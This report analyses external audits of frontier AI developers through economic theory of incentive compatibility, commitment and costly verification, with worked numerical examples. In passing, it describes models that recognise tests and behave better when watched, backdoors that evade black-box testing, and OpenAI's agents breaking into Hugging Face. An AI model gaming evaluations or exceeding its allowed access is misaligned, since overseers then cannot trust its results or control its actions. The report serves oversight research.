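# Audit access to frontier AI models: credible commitments and truthful disclosure in oversight agreements

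## The problem: audits that depend on the audited company's cooperation

A few companies train the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, and hold nearly all the information about what these models can do and how well their safeguards work. In an audit, an outsider uses information the public does not have to check a company's claims about its models and practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures a model or an organisation. It counts as "frontier" any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art.

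Accountants and food inspectors have long done comparable work, but AI audits depend far more on the goodwill of the company being audited. The developer (the company that trains the frontier model) usually decides whether outsiders get access, what they see and for how long. In a January 2026 survey of the field, Brundage and colleagues found that developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that they negotiated one by one. The European Union and California now impose some legal duties in this area, but much still depends on promises. Where it does, it matters whether outsiders can believe a promise of access, and whether a developer gains by reporting truthfully when either side may later break its word.

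### Who knows what, and who wants what

The developer knows the most about its model because it holds the training records, unpublished test results, incident reports and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It has good reasons to invite an audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an outsider may catch a fault before it becomes a costly incident, and that a good audit can win over cautious customers or serve as evidence in court. But the developer also wants to release on schedule, which puts pressure on its safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Some of its secrecy is justified. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some has commercial value.

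Evaluators are outside organisations that test models or examine safety practices and have no legal powers. They know testing methods, and some have seen inside several companies, but they do not know what a company chose to leave out. They want accurate findings and the freedom to publish them, but they also want to be given access again, which gives the developer leverage over them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this need shaped the design of its pilot assessment. One result was that METR offered companies a silent exit, the right to leave the assessment without the public learning that they had taken part or left.

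A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order audits or impose penalties. It usually knows less about a given model than the developer or the evaluator. It aims to prevent harm, but its budget is limited and its priorities can shift with a change of government. Government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are part of the state but act as evaluators when they test a model at a developer's invitation.

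The public, including customers, investors and insurers, sees only what the company and its evaluators publish. A reader of a clean report cannot easily tell whether the evaluator looked hard and found nothing or never saw the relevant evidence.

### From the promise to the response

An audit begins with a promise of access, which is easy to make because the expense and embarrassment come later. The developer can narrow the promise when it drafts the contract. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for evaluators working inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but judged that they fell short of the pledge. A regulator also makes promises at this stage that it may regret after a scandal, such as keeping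 trade secrets confidential or going easy on a company that reports its own faults.

Training takes place largely out of evaluators' sight. A developer can keep its promise to the letter by showing an evaluator only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that it plans to release. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only that checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Staff may also use a model inside the company long before its release. The developer also chooses what to log, and it cannot later hand over records it never kept.

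When the evaluator or the regulator requests particular models, files or interviews, the developer can refuse, stall or send a flattering selection. Financial auditors respond to unjustified refusal by drawing an adverse inference, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. The regulator can also renege, either by demanding more than it said it would or by not asking at all. Suppose it announced that it would audit a fifth of all developers. If the announcement frightened every developer into honesty, the audits would cost money and find nothing, so the regulator would have a reason to skip them.

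Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and sometimes get only days. They also describe tight query limits, updates that invalidate earlier results, and weaker versions of a model that companies swap in without notice when their servers are overloaded. Companies often decline to guarantee that they will keep the evaluator's test material out of later training. Most of this probably involves no bad faith, but an evaluator can seldom tell a substitution caused by overloaded servers from one meant to mislead.

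The developer can also influence the audit at the report stage if the contract lets it approve the text. METR avoided this in its pilot by sending participants a draft for notice rather than approval one week before the planned publication date, and by making only minor edits in response. Even if the developer has no right of approval, an evaluator may soften its criticism to protect future access, a pressure that Brundage and colleagues also describe.

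A developer with the right to redact specified information before publication can use that right to remove awkward facts as well as trade secrets. METR had to decide whether the redacted material was relevant to its conclusions about risk, and called that a subjective judgment. Some colourful details supporting its main claims were removed without a note in the text. An evaluator who has read the full version can at least vouch publicly for the redactions, as METR had earlier done for an Anthropic safety document.

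If withdrawals are not disclosed, a developer that dislikes its audit results can drop out at publication without readers knowing. The remaining companies may then look better than the industry as a whole, and readers cannot correct for the missing ones. A regulator can also break its word by releasing material it had agreed to protect.

In the last stage, the developer may fix the fault, dispute the finding, or promise a repair and not carry it out. Brundage and colleagues recommend including the company's objections in the final record so that readers can judge the dispute. This is also when the regulator's earlier assurances become hard to keep. If the regulator punishes a developer for a fault that the developer volunteered, other companies will volunteer less. If it threatens a penalty and then spares a popular product, they will take its next threat less seriously.

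### What an evaluator gets to see

"Access" can range from a login to working on site at the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With grey-box access, evaluators get partial access to the model's internals. They might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. With white-box access, they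 can see all the internal signals and set the objective of the fine-tuning.

Each additional level of access makes an audit more accurate. Nobody can try every possible input, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a specific trigger. An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities can estimate how often a rare output would occur without waiting for it to appear in samples. But greater access also reduces the developer's security somewhat, since the same probabilities can reveal the model's size and architecture.

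Information about the model covers its training data, how the developer deploys it, and the developer's internal test results and safety measures. Charnock and colleagues grade the disclosure of each from minimal to comprehensive. For internal tests, a minimal disclosure is little more than a yes or no. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts, which an evaluator could use to check such an assurance.

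Brundage and colleagues extend the list to the organisation itself, adding records of computing use, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. Interviews matter because an evaluator can learn little from a written release procedure about what happened the night before a launch. They also matter because risk exists throughout the company, so an audit can correctly assess a well-guarded public product and still miss an internal research model with broader permissions.

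The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into Access Levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with mostly minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. They consider AL2 something developers can already provide, while outsiders had not yet tried AL3 on closed models. AL1 includes the 20 business days, so the week that evaluators got for the two Claude models fell short of even the lowest level. One kind of access seldom replaces another. For example, an evaluator with the complete training data would still struggle to find a backdoor through queries alone.

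Access Levels describe what goes into an evaluation, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Time and access | Can catch | Can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
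| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
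| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

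The important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 the evaluator largely takes the developer's statements at face value, and at AAL-2 it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. This is realistic, but it also means that the audits available when they wrote assumed the good faith that a sceptical outsider would most want to test.

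Terms for levels of audit access are not yet standardized. Charnock and colleagues class a view of the chain of thought as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. A company that announces "grey-box access" may therefore be offering only what Charnock and colleagues would call black-box access.

### Four terms from economics

Economists have studied similar problems in tax, insurance and finance, and four of their terms recur in the argument about AI audits.

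A mechanism is a set of rules that sets who reports what, who checks, and what happens after each outcome. An example is a law that requires developers to file safety test results, has a regulator audit one filing in five, and imposes a fine for false filings.

A set of rules is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by hiding a bad test result, and the regulator audits one filing in five. If an audit always exposes the lie, the fine must be at least $50 million to remove the incentive to lie, because a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million cancels the gain. If an audit exposes only one lie in ten, the fine must be at least $500 million. Auditors with less access expose fewer lies, so the fines must be larger. An AAL-1 audit will rarely expose deliberate concealment, and a regulator that relied on such audits alone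 could hardly set a fine high enough to deter it.

The participation constraint requires that a party gain at least as much by joining an arrangement as by staying out. A developer that can legally release a model without an audit will accept one only if the added trust is worth more to it than the delay and the risk of leaks.

Commitment is a party's ability to bind itself now to an action it may not want to take later. A developer makes a commitment when it signs a contract that lets an evaluator publish without its approval, at least if the evaluator can enforce the contract. Announcing an intention to be transparent is not a commitment. Reneging means breaking or withdrawing from a promise once keeping it is no longer in the party's interest.

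### When the developer does not know either

Many economic models of disclosure start from a party that knows some private fact and chooses whether to reveal it, such as a seller who knows that a car has a bad gearbox. AI developers often lack such knowledge about their models. Brundage and colleagues give developers' limited understanding of their own systems as a reason for audits, separate from conflicts of interest. Pre-deployment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a model might do, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

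A developer may sincerely report that its model lacks a dangerous capability and be wrong. This weakens any theory in which the right penalty is enough to elicit the truth. A fine for false reports will sometimes punish honest error unless the regulator can distinguish error from fraud, which requires deep access. Worse, a duty to report all findings gives a developer a reason to look less hard. However, an audit is worth more to a developer if it may teach the developer something about its own product, which makes the participation constraint easier to meet.

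### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Economic theory can identify the exact conditions under which honesty is in a party's interest, given stated assumptions about who knows what and who can commit, but AI companies may not fit those assumptions. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the theory predicts, usually for small stakes. Field studies of audits in other industries involve real money and real inspectors, but those inspectors often measure something better understood than a frontier model.

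Access agreements show what each side may do on paper, including who can redact and who can leave the agreement. The companies' conduct is a better test of whether a promise held once it became inconvenient, but the cases are few and recent, and outsiders know only of those that became public. Statutes establish what a regulator may compel, but only enforcement can show how often it will use that power.

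Finally, engineers can show whether a developer can prove facts about a model without revealing its secrets. The organisation OpenMined tested one system for doing this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. By January 2026, the system had run only on small models outside commercial use.

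## Theory: truthful reporting when audit rules are binding

The economic theory of audits starts with the easier case, in which the regulator follows the rules it announces, even if it would later prefer not to. These rules set how often it will audit each kind of report and the consequences for the developer of each outcome. A regulator that can bind itself does at least as well as one that cannot, because it could always commit to doing whatever the other would have done. Results from this case therefore set an upper limit on what audits can achieve.

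### The revelation principle

A regulator cannot compare every set of rules it could write, but the revelation principle narrows the search. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) credits the principle to Gibbard (1973) and Myerson (1979). Under this principle, whatever results a set of rules produces when each party plays it as well as it can, some simpler set produces too. In the simpler set, each party only has to report what it privately knows, and it does best by reporting truthfully.

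To see why, imagine a licensing scheme with forms, deadlines and appeals. A developer with a safe model does best by filing early and gets a licence. A developer with an unsafe model does best by filing late and paying a small fine. The regulator could replace the scheme with one question, "Is the model safe?", and promise that each answer leads to the result that kind of developer got under the old scheme. If the developer with the unsafe model answered "safe", it would get the result of filing early. That was already worse for it than filing late, so it answers truthfully.

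A regulator that wants to know whether any rules could achieve its goal therefore needs to study only those that make truthful reporting the best choice, because if none of those work, no others will. The principle does not imply that truthful reporting is easy to obtain or that existing rules produce it.

The argument depends on the regulator keeping its promise. Under the new scheme, the regulator learns from the first answer that the model is unsafe, which it might never have learned under the old one, and must still impose only the small fine. A developer that expects the regulator to use the admission against it has no reason to admit anything.

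The revelation principle also requires that every party be able to make every report. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a collector who demands payments from people whose wealth he does not know. They had to prove their own version of the principle because a poor person cannot pass as rich by paying more than they own. AI audits may have a similar feature, since a developer with complete test logs can produce evidence that a developer without them cannot.

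### Which reports to audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, built the standard model of a party that can check a report only at a cost. A firm raises money from an investor for a project, and only the firm sees the return. An audit reveals the return exactly but uses resources. Before the project starts, the two sides agree on what the firm will pay and which returns will lead to an audit.

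Townsend shows that the firm will follow such a contract only if its payment is the same whenever there is no audit. Otherwise it would always report whichever unaudited return required the smallest payment. The payment after an audit plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed amount, or the firm would never request an audit. Under his assumptions, the best contract requires audits only when returns are low. It resembles an ordinary loan, with a fixed repayment unless the firm defaults and submits to an investigation.

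Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, found a similar pattern for a firm whose prices a regulator sets. The firm knows its costs and has an incentive to overstate them. The regulator's best policy is to audit reports of high costs and order a refund to consumers if the true costs turn out to be lower. In a companion paper, *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (1984), they study a regulator and a firm that deal with each other over many periods, and assume that the regulator can commit to one policy for the whole time.

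In both models, the audited reports are those that benefit the party making them. For an AI developer, the beneficial report is usually that its system is safe, because developers rarely gain by exaggerating a danger.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is unsafe with probability 0.2 and only its developer knows whether it is. If the developer admits the model is unsafe, it loses 10 through repairs, delay and any penalty. If it lies and an audit catches the lie, it loses 40 in all. An audit costs the regulator 1 and always detects a lie. The regulator audits a share q of "safe" reports and accepts every "unsafe" report without an audit.

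A developer with an unsafe model loses 10 by telling the truth and expects to lose 40q by lying, where q is the share of "safe" reports that the regulator audits. Lying is no better than telling the truth when 40q is at least 10, so the regulator must audit at least a quarter of "safe" reports. At exactly a quarter the developer is indifferent, and economists usually assume that it then tells the truth. A slightly higher rate would make honesty strictly better. When every developer is honest, 80% of reports are "safe", so the expected audit cost per model is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2.

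If the regulator audited every "safe" report instead, it would spend 0.8 per model and reports would be no more honest. Townsend explains in an extension of his model that when an audit is certain, a liar expects to lose far more than is needed to deter it, so the regulator can make audits less likely until lying is only just unprofitable. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) showed that random audits are optimal in very general circumstances, with taxes and insurance as its main cases. Both sides must trust the random draw, which Townsend imagines as a draw from an urn whose odds they both know.

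Mookherjee and Png also found that the rule-maker should reward people whom an audit shows to be honest. To see why, suppose that each developer in the example pays a deposit of 4 when it reports "safe". The regulator keeps the deposit unless an audit confirms the report, in which case it returns the deposit and adds 20. A liar still loses 40 in all if an audit catches it, but it now also loses 4 if it is not audited. Auditing one "safe" report in six is then enough to deter lying, which cuts the expected audit cost to about 0.13. Honest developers break even on average, since five lose 4 for every one that gains 20.

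If the regulator went further and set a deposit of 9, it would need to audit only one "safe" report in 31, but it would have to pay 270 to each honest developer it audited. Border and Sobel found that without a limit on rewards there may be no best scheme, because a larger and rarer reward always saves a little more. They imposed a limit partly because nobody would believe a promise of unlimited payment, so credibility matters even in a theory that assumes binding rules.

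### Discounts for admitting a fault

The gap between 10 and 40 in the example is a discount for confessing. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. Let r be the penalty for reporting one's own violation, s the penalty for being caught, and p the chance of an audit. People report if r is no greater than p × s, and the best policy sets r equal to p × s. The example fits this rule with p = 1/4, since 10 is a quarter of 40.

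The discount need not make violations more attractive, because a violator expects to lose 10 with or without it. But the regulator no longer has to audit those who confess, so it spends 0.2 per model, compared with 0.25 if it took no reports and audited a quarter of all models. The saving is small because unsafe models are uncommon in this example. For AI, the information is probably worth more than the saving. With reports, the regulator learns of every unsafe model in time to act, whereas without them it would miss three-quarters of unsafe models, or 15% of all models.

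Kaplow and Shavell found two further advantages. A developer that dislikes risk would prefer a certain loss of 10 to a one-in-four chance of losing 40. In theory nobody lies, so the law can also threaten liars with prison without jailing anyone.

Developers might admit a small fault to hide a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell propose auditing some admissions too, at rates that fall as the admitted fault becomes more serious. Suppose that admitting a minor fault costs 4 and that the other numbers stay the same. A developer with a serious fault that admits only a minor one loses 4 for certain and a further 36 if an audit catches it. The regulator must audit one in six admissions of a minor fault to bring this developer's average loss to 10. It audits a quarter of the clean reports and none of the admissions of a serious fault.

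A larger discount lets the regulator audit less, but it also gives developers less reason to spend money on preventing faults. If admitting that a model is unsafe cost only 4, the regulator could audit just a tenth of "safe" reports. The regulator also controls only part of the cost of admission, because it can waive a fine but cannot give back the sales that a developer loses while it repairs the model.

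### Capped fines and imperfect audits

In theory, the cheapest policy combines enormous fines with very few audits. Economists trace this idea to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. If a caught lie cost the developer 400, the regulator could audit one "safe" report in 40 and spend 0.02 per model. In practice, the law limits fines, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The section on laws covers the actual limits for AI developers.

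Audits also miss some lies. Let s be the total loss from a caught lie and d the share of lies that an audit exposes. Truthful reporting is worthwhile when q × d × s is at least 10, so the regulator must audit a share of at least 10/(d × s). Kaplow and Shavell adjust their rule for errors in the same way.

| Total cost of a caught lie | Lies that an audit exposes | "Safe" reports to audit | Expected audit cost per model |
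|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All | A quarter | 0.2 |
| 20 | All | Half | 0.4 |
| 10 | All | All | 0.8 |
| 40 | Half | Half | 0.4 |
| 20 | Half | All | 0.8 |
| 40 | One in ten | No rate is enough | None works |

The last row comes closest to an AAL-1 audit, and there even an audit of every developer would not make honesty pay.

Shallow audits can deter lying for less money than deep ones when fines are high, but deep access becomes more important when fines are low. Suppose that a shallow audit costs 1 and exposes half of all lies, while a deep one costs 3 and exposes all of them. If a developer loses 40 when caught lying, the regulator can deter lying with shallow audits of half the "safe" reports, at 0.4 per model, or deep audits of a quarter, at 0.6. If the law caps that loss at 15, shallow audits fail even when the regulator audits every report, while deep audits of two-thirds of "safe" reports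 still work.

Audits can also wrongly find that a truthful developer lied. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when a scheme works perfectly, all the guilty confess, so everyone the regulator punishes for a false report is innocent. If audits wrongly found 5% of safe models unsafe, the developer of a safe model would expect to lose 0.25 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.5 with each report.

The regulator has to audit more often when a developer is unsure whether its own model is safe. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the model is unsafe, and that the penalty for a false "safe" report applies even if the developer was unsure. If the regulator audits a quarter of "safe" reports, the developer expects to lose 5 by reporting "safe" and 10 by reporting "unsafe", so it reports "safe". The regulator would have to audit half of all "safe" reports to change that decision. Auditing a quarter,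 as in the original example, is enough only for developers that are certain their models are unsafe.

Regulators may also lack the staff for the audits they need. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, studied a principal who divides a good among several agents and can audit only some of them. The best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to what each agent receives. In the example, suppose there are ten developers and the regulator has the staff for only one audit. If the other nine are honest, a liar faces about a one-in-eight chance of an audit and expects to lose only 5. The regulator would then have to make a "safe" report less valuable, perhaps by allowing only a limited release at first.

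### Licences that only compliant developers would buy

Singh and colleagues study a regulator that cannot inspect a model's internals and sees only test results. The regulator publishes a menu of licences, and a developer pays an entry fee to choose one. Each licence sets how much the developer may charge for its service after each possible test result, up to a cap. The regulator wants developers with compliant models to expect to earn more than the fee, and all others to expect no profit and stay out by choice. Singh and colleagues call this the perfect market outcome.

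They describe each model by its evidence distribution, meaning the probability of each possible test result. Their main theorem is that a menu with the perfect market outcome exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed and convex set, called a credal set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and "closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary.

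The set of banned models must be convex because a mixture earns the average of what its parts would earn. If a licence covers the fee for the mixture, it must also cover the fee for at least one of the parts. If a rule bans two models but allows a mixture of them, the regulator must therefore either admit a banned model or exclude the permitted mixture. If the banned set is closed and convex, the regulator can always find a licence that is profitable for a given compliant model and for no banned one.

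Suppose a rule requires 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for the first group and 55% for the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 72.5% for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues treat this as a way around the rule, because neither model has improved. That seems too strict if the rule is about the service users receive, since both groups do get 72.5% accuracy. The theorem holds on either view, so no menu can admit this service while excluding both models.

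This result is a problem for safety rules that are checklists, as many are. A regulator may be able to enforce a cybersecurity test and a biology test separately but have no menu that enforces both perfectly, because the models that fail at least one test do not usually form a convex set. The regulator could also ban all mixtures of banned models, which keeps out non-compliant developers but excludes some compliant ones. Or it could set its threshold on an average, such as accuracy weighted across groups, because a rule of this kind always meets the convexity condition.

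When the condition holds, the regulator can build licences from ordinary statistical tests. The test assumes that the model is non-compliant, and the developer may earn up to the cap if the results refute this. In one experiment the fee was 15 and the cap 250, so under a simple pass-or-fail licence a non-compliant model could pass at most 6% of the time (15/250).

That experiment used a standard set of bird photographs in which the background often indicates the type of bird. The regulator wanted to keep out classifiers that relied on the background. The licence of a classifier trained not to rely on it grew to the cap, while an ordinary classifier never earned back its fee. In a simulation of a fairness rule, no unfair developer could expect to profit, but some compliant developers near the limit also stayed out.

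None of these experiments involved a frontier model. Singh and colleagues define compliance by the test evidence, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would count as compliant. Their scheme also needs a regulator with the power to limit what a developer charges.

### Declaring how a model will be used

The second model of binding audit rules for AI concerns a more detailed kind of report. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a company deploying an AI system must declare in advance what mix of tasks the system will face. The auditor draws its test cases from the declared mix and certifies the system if it fails rarely enough, so the company has a reason to overstate the share of easy tasks.

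The regulator can later compare the declaration with the system's actual traffic and charge a penalty. deVadoss uses a scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an accurate forecast. For each task, the formula adds up the squared differences between each task type's declared share and the outcome, which is 1 for the type that arrived and 0 for the others. The regulator charges the average score multiplied by a penalty weight, so the expected charge is lowest when the declaration is accurate.

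deVadoss proves that no finite weight makes the company perfectly honest. When the company misstates its declaration slightly, its chance of a certificate rises in proportion to the lie, while the extra penalty rises with the square of the lie, so a small enough lie almost always benefits the company. In the worked example, a developer could only lie completely or not at all, so a fixed penalty was enough. Here the regulator can only limit how much extra failure a certificate hides, and that limit shrinks as the square root of the weight grows.

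deVadoss simulated 500 cases, each with eight types of task and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The table shows how a profit-maximising company would behave, with the weight measured in units of the certificate's value.

| Penalty weight | Cases in which honesty was best | Unjustified certificates, where the true failure rate was too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

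The simulated results at a weight of 10 are far better than the proof guarantees. Failure rates in the simulation ranged from 1% to 12%, and for that range the formula allows almost five percentage points of extra failure to go undisclosed in a certificate. To guarantee a limit of half a point, the regulator would need a weight of about 970. A regulator that relied on the simulated figures would be assuming that real deployments resemble the simulated ones.

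The penalty can also deter honest companies from applying. Even an accurate declaration gets a score above zero, because nobody can predict which task will arrive next. With eight equally common types of task and a weight of 10, an honest company would pay almost nine times the value of its certificate. The regulator could refund the amount an accurate declaration would be charged without weakening the incentive to report truthfully, because that amount depends only on the traffic and not on what the company declared.

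deVadoss also proposes a sealed audit for systems that behave better when they recognise a test. The auditor picks a random sample of real future interactions and publishes an encrypted record of the choice before any of them take place. It reveals the choice afterwards, so the system cannot know which interactions count and the auditor cannot change the sample later. In the calculations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% cut its failures by 60% whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, an ordinary audit certified it 74% of the time, against 0.2% for a sealed audit.

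All the evidence in deVadoss's paper is synthetic, with no tests on a language model or working product. DeVadoss designed the simulations after drafting the proofs, so the simulations illustrate the results but do not test them independently. The scheme also needs someone who can observe real traffic, such as a cloud provider, and an independent judge of which outcomes count as failures. A company that controlled that judgment could corrupt even a sealed audit.

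## Theory: auditing when the regulator can break its own rules

In the worked example, the regulator kept every developer honest by auditing a quarter of "safe" reports, although none of those audits found a lie. A regulator that is free to change its mind will want to skip the audits, and developers will expect it to.

Economists met this problem early in tax collection. An article in the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (1986) describes a scheme in which the tax agency audits everyone who reports an income below a cutoff. Because an audit is certain, these people report truthfully, so the audits uncover no lies. The agency must still carry them out, or people with high incomes would start reporting low ones.

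The best audit policy to announce is usually no longer the best policy once the tax returns are in, and taxpayers who know this ignore the announcement. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) call such threats "empty" in *The Tax Compliance Game*. In their model, the agency therefore announces nothing and decides whether to audit only after reading each report. Graetz and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

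In the AI example's equilibrium, some developers with unsafe models lie and the regulator audits some reports. Universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium, because the regulator would stop auditing and a developer with an unsafe model could then lie without penalty. If every developer with an unsafe model lied, the regulator would audit every report, and each of those developers would lose 40 instead of 10, so that cannot be an equilibrium either.

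### How often developers lie

The amount of lying depends on how much the regulator gains by catching a lie. Suppose it gains 8, mainly because it can then keep an unsafe model off the market. The other numbers stay the same: a fifth of models are unsafe, a developer loses 10 if it admits its model is unsafe and 40 if it is caught lying, and an audit costs the regulator 1 and always detects a lie.

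An audit is worthwhile if the chance that a "safe" report is false, multiplied by 8, is at least 1, so the regulator is indifferent when exactly one "safe" report in eight is false. Let x be the share of developers with unsafe models who lie. Then 0.2x of all models are falsely reported as safe and 0.8 are truthfully reported as safe, so the condition is 0.2x/(0.8 + 0.2x) = 1/8, which gives x = 4/7. If developers lied more often, the regulator would audit every "safe" report, and if they lied less often, it would audit none.

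The developer's calculation has not changed. The developer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the regulator audits a quarter of "safe" reports, so the regulator audits at that rate in equilibrium.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe. Their developers admit about 86 of them and lie about the other 114. The regulator receives 914 "safe" reports, audits 229 of them, catches about 29 lies and misses about 86, or 8.6% of all models. A regulator that had to keep its rules would audit 200 models and learn of every unsafe one. Developers gain nothing from the difference, since one with an unsafe model still expects to lose 10 whether it lies or admits, so the whole loss falls on the regulator and the public.

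The table shows how the result changes when one number changes at a time.

| Case | Developers with unsafe models who lie | "Safe" reports audited | Audits per 1,000 models | Unsafe models missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must keep its rules | None | 1/4 | 200 | 0 |
| Regulator is free to change its mind | 4/7 | 1/4 | 229 | 86 |
| Free regulator, caught lie costs the developer 80 | 4/7 | 1/8 | 114 | 100 |
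| Free regulator, detected lie worth 16 to it | 4/15 | 1/4 | 213 | 40 |
| Free regulator, one model in ten unsafe | All | None | 0 | 100 |
| Free regulator, audit exposes half of lies | All | None | 0 | 200 |

Doubling the penalty to 80 does not reduce lying. When rules were binding, a very high penalty was the cheapest way to get honest reports, and Graetz and colleagues repeat a joke that the standard theory of punishment tends to recommend hanging with probability zero. Here the penalty does not enter the regulator's calculation, so 4/7 of developers with unsafe models still lie. The regulator now needs to audit only an eighth of "safe" reports to keep these developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Because it audits half as often, more lies go undetected.

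Doubling the value of a detected lie to 16 cuts the rate of lying to 4/15, because the regulator is willing to audit when only one "safe" report in 16 is false. Halving the cost of an audit has the same effect. So a regulator that cannot commit gains more from cheaper audits, or from placing more value on detecting lies, than from heavier penalties.

This result assumes that the regulator gains nothing from the penalty itself. In the tax model, the agency keeps the fine, so a higher fine gives it more reason to audit, and both lying and auditing fall. The assumption fits an AI regulator better, at least to the extent that a developer's loss consists of repairs, delay and lost sales, because the regulator collects none of these.

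Graetz and colleagues also allow for taxpayers who always tell the truth. A few such taxpayers do not change the total number of false reports. If a fifth of developers always told the truth, the others would lie 5/7 of the time instead of 4/7, and the regulator would still receive 114 false reports.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying because the regulator never audits and every lie succeeds. In one, only one model in ten is unsafe, so even if every developer of an unsafe model lies, only one "safe" report in ten is false, which is too few to justify an audit. In the other, an audit exposes only half of all lies, so its expected benefit is at most 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.8, which is also too low. The earlier comparison of a shallow audit, which cost 1 and exposed half of lies, with a deep one, which cost 3 and exposed all of them, assumed that the regulator would carry them out.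 If detecting a lie is worth 8, it would carry out neither. Detecting a lie would have to be worth more than 10 to justify the shallow audit and more than 15 to justify the deep one.

A limited budget causes a further problem, which Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, call congestion. Each additional liar makes the agency less likely to audit any of the others. They found that when the agency cannot afford all the audits it wants, the usual outcome is that everyone who could gain by lying does so. Suppose the AI regulator can afford 200 audits per 1,000 models, fewer than the 229 it would choose. Everyone with an unsafe model then lies, because a one-in-five chance of being audited means an expected loss of only 8. The regulator catches 40 lies and misses 160. A regulator that could commit could keep every developer honest with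 the same 200 audits, provided that developers expected honesty from one another.

Tax agencies do run short of staff. Graetz and colleagues cite figures showing that in 1979 an American matching program found 9.4 million cases of under-reported income. The agency investigated 3.6 million of them, although investigations brought in ten times their cost on average.

### Partial lies and contracts that make audits worthwhile

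Real reports are rarely a choice between "safe" and "unsafe". In *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984), revised as *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986), Reinganum and Wilde let taxpayers under-report their income by any amount and let the agency decide how hard to check each return. In equilibrium, people under-report, but those with higher incomes do so by less, and the agency puts less effort into verifying returns that report higher incomes.

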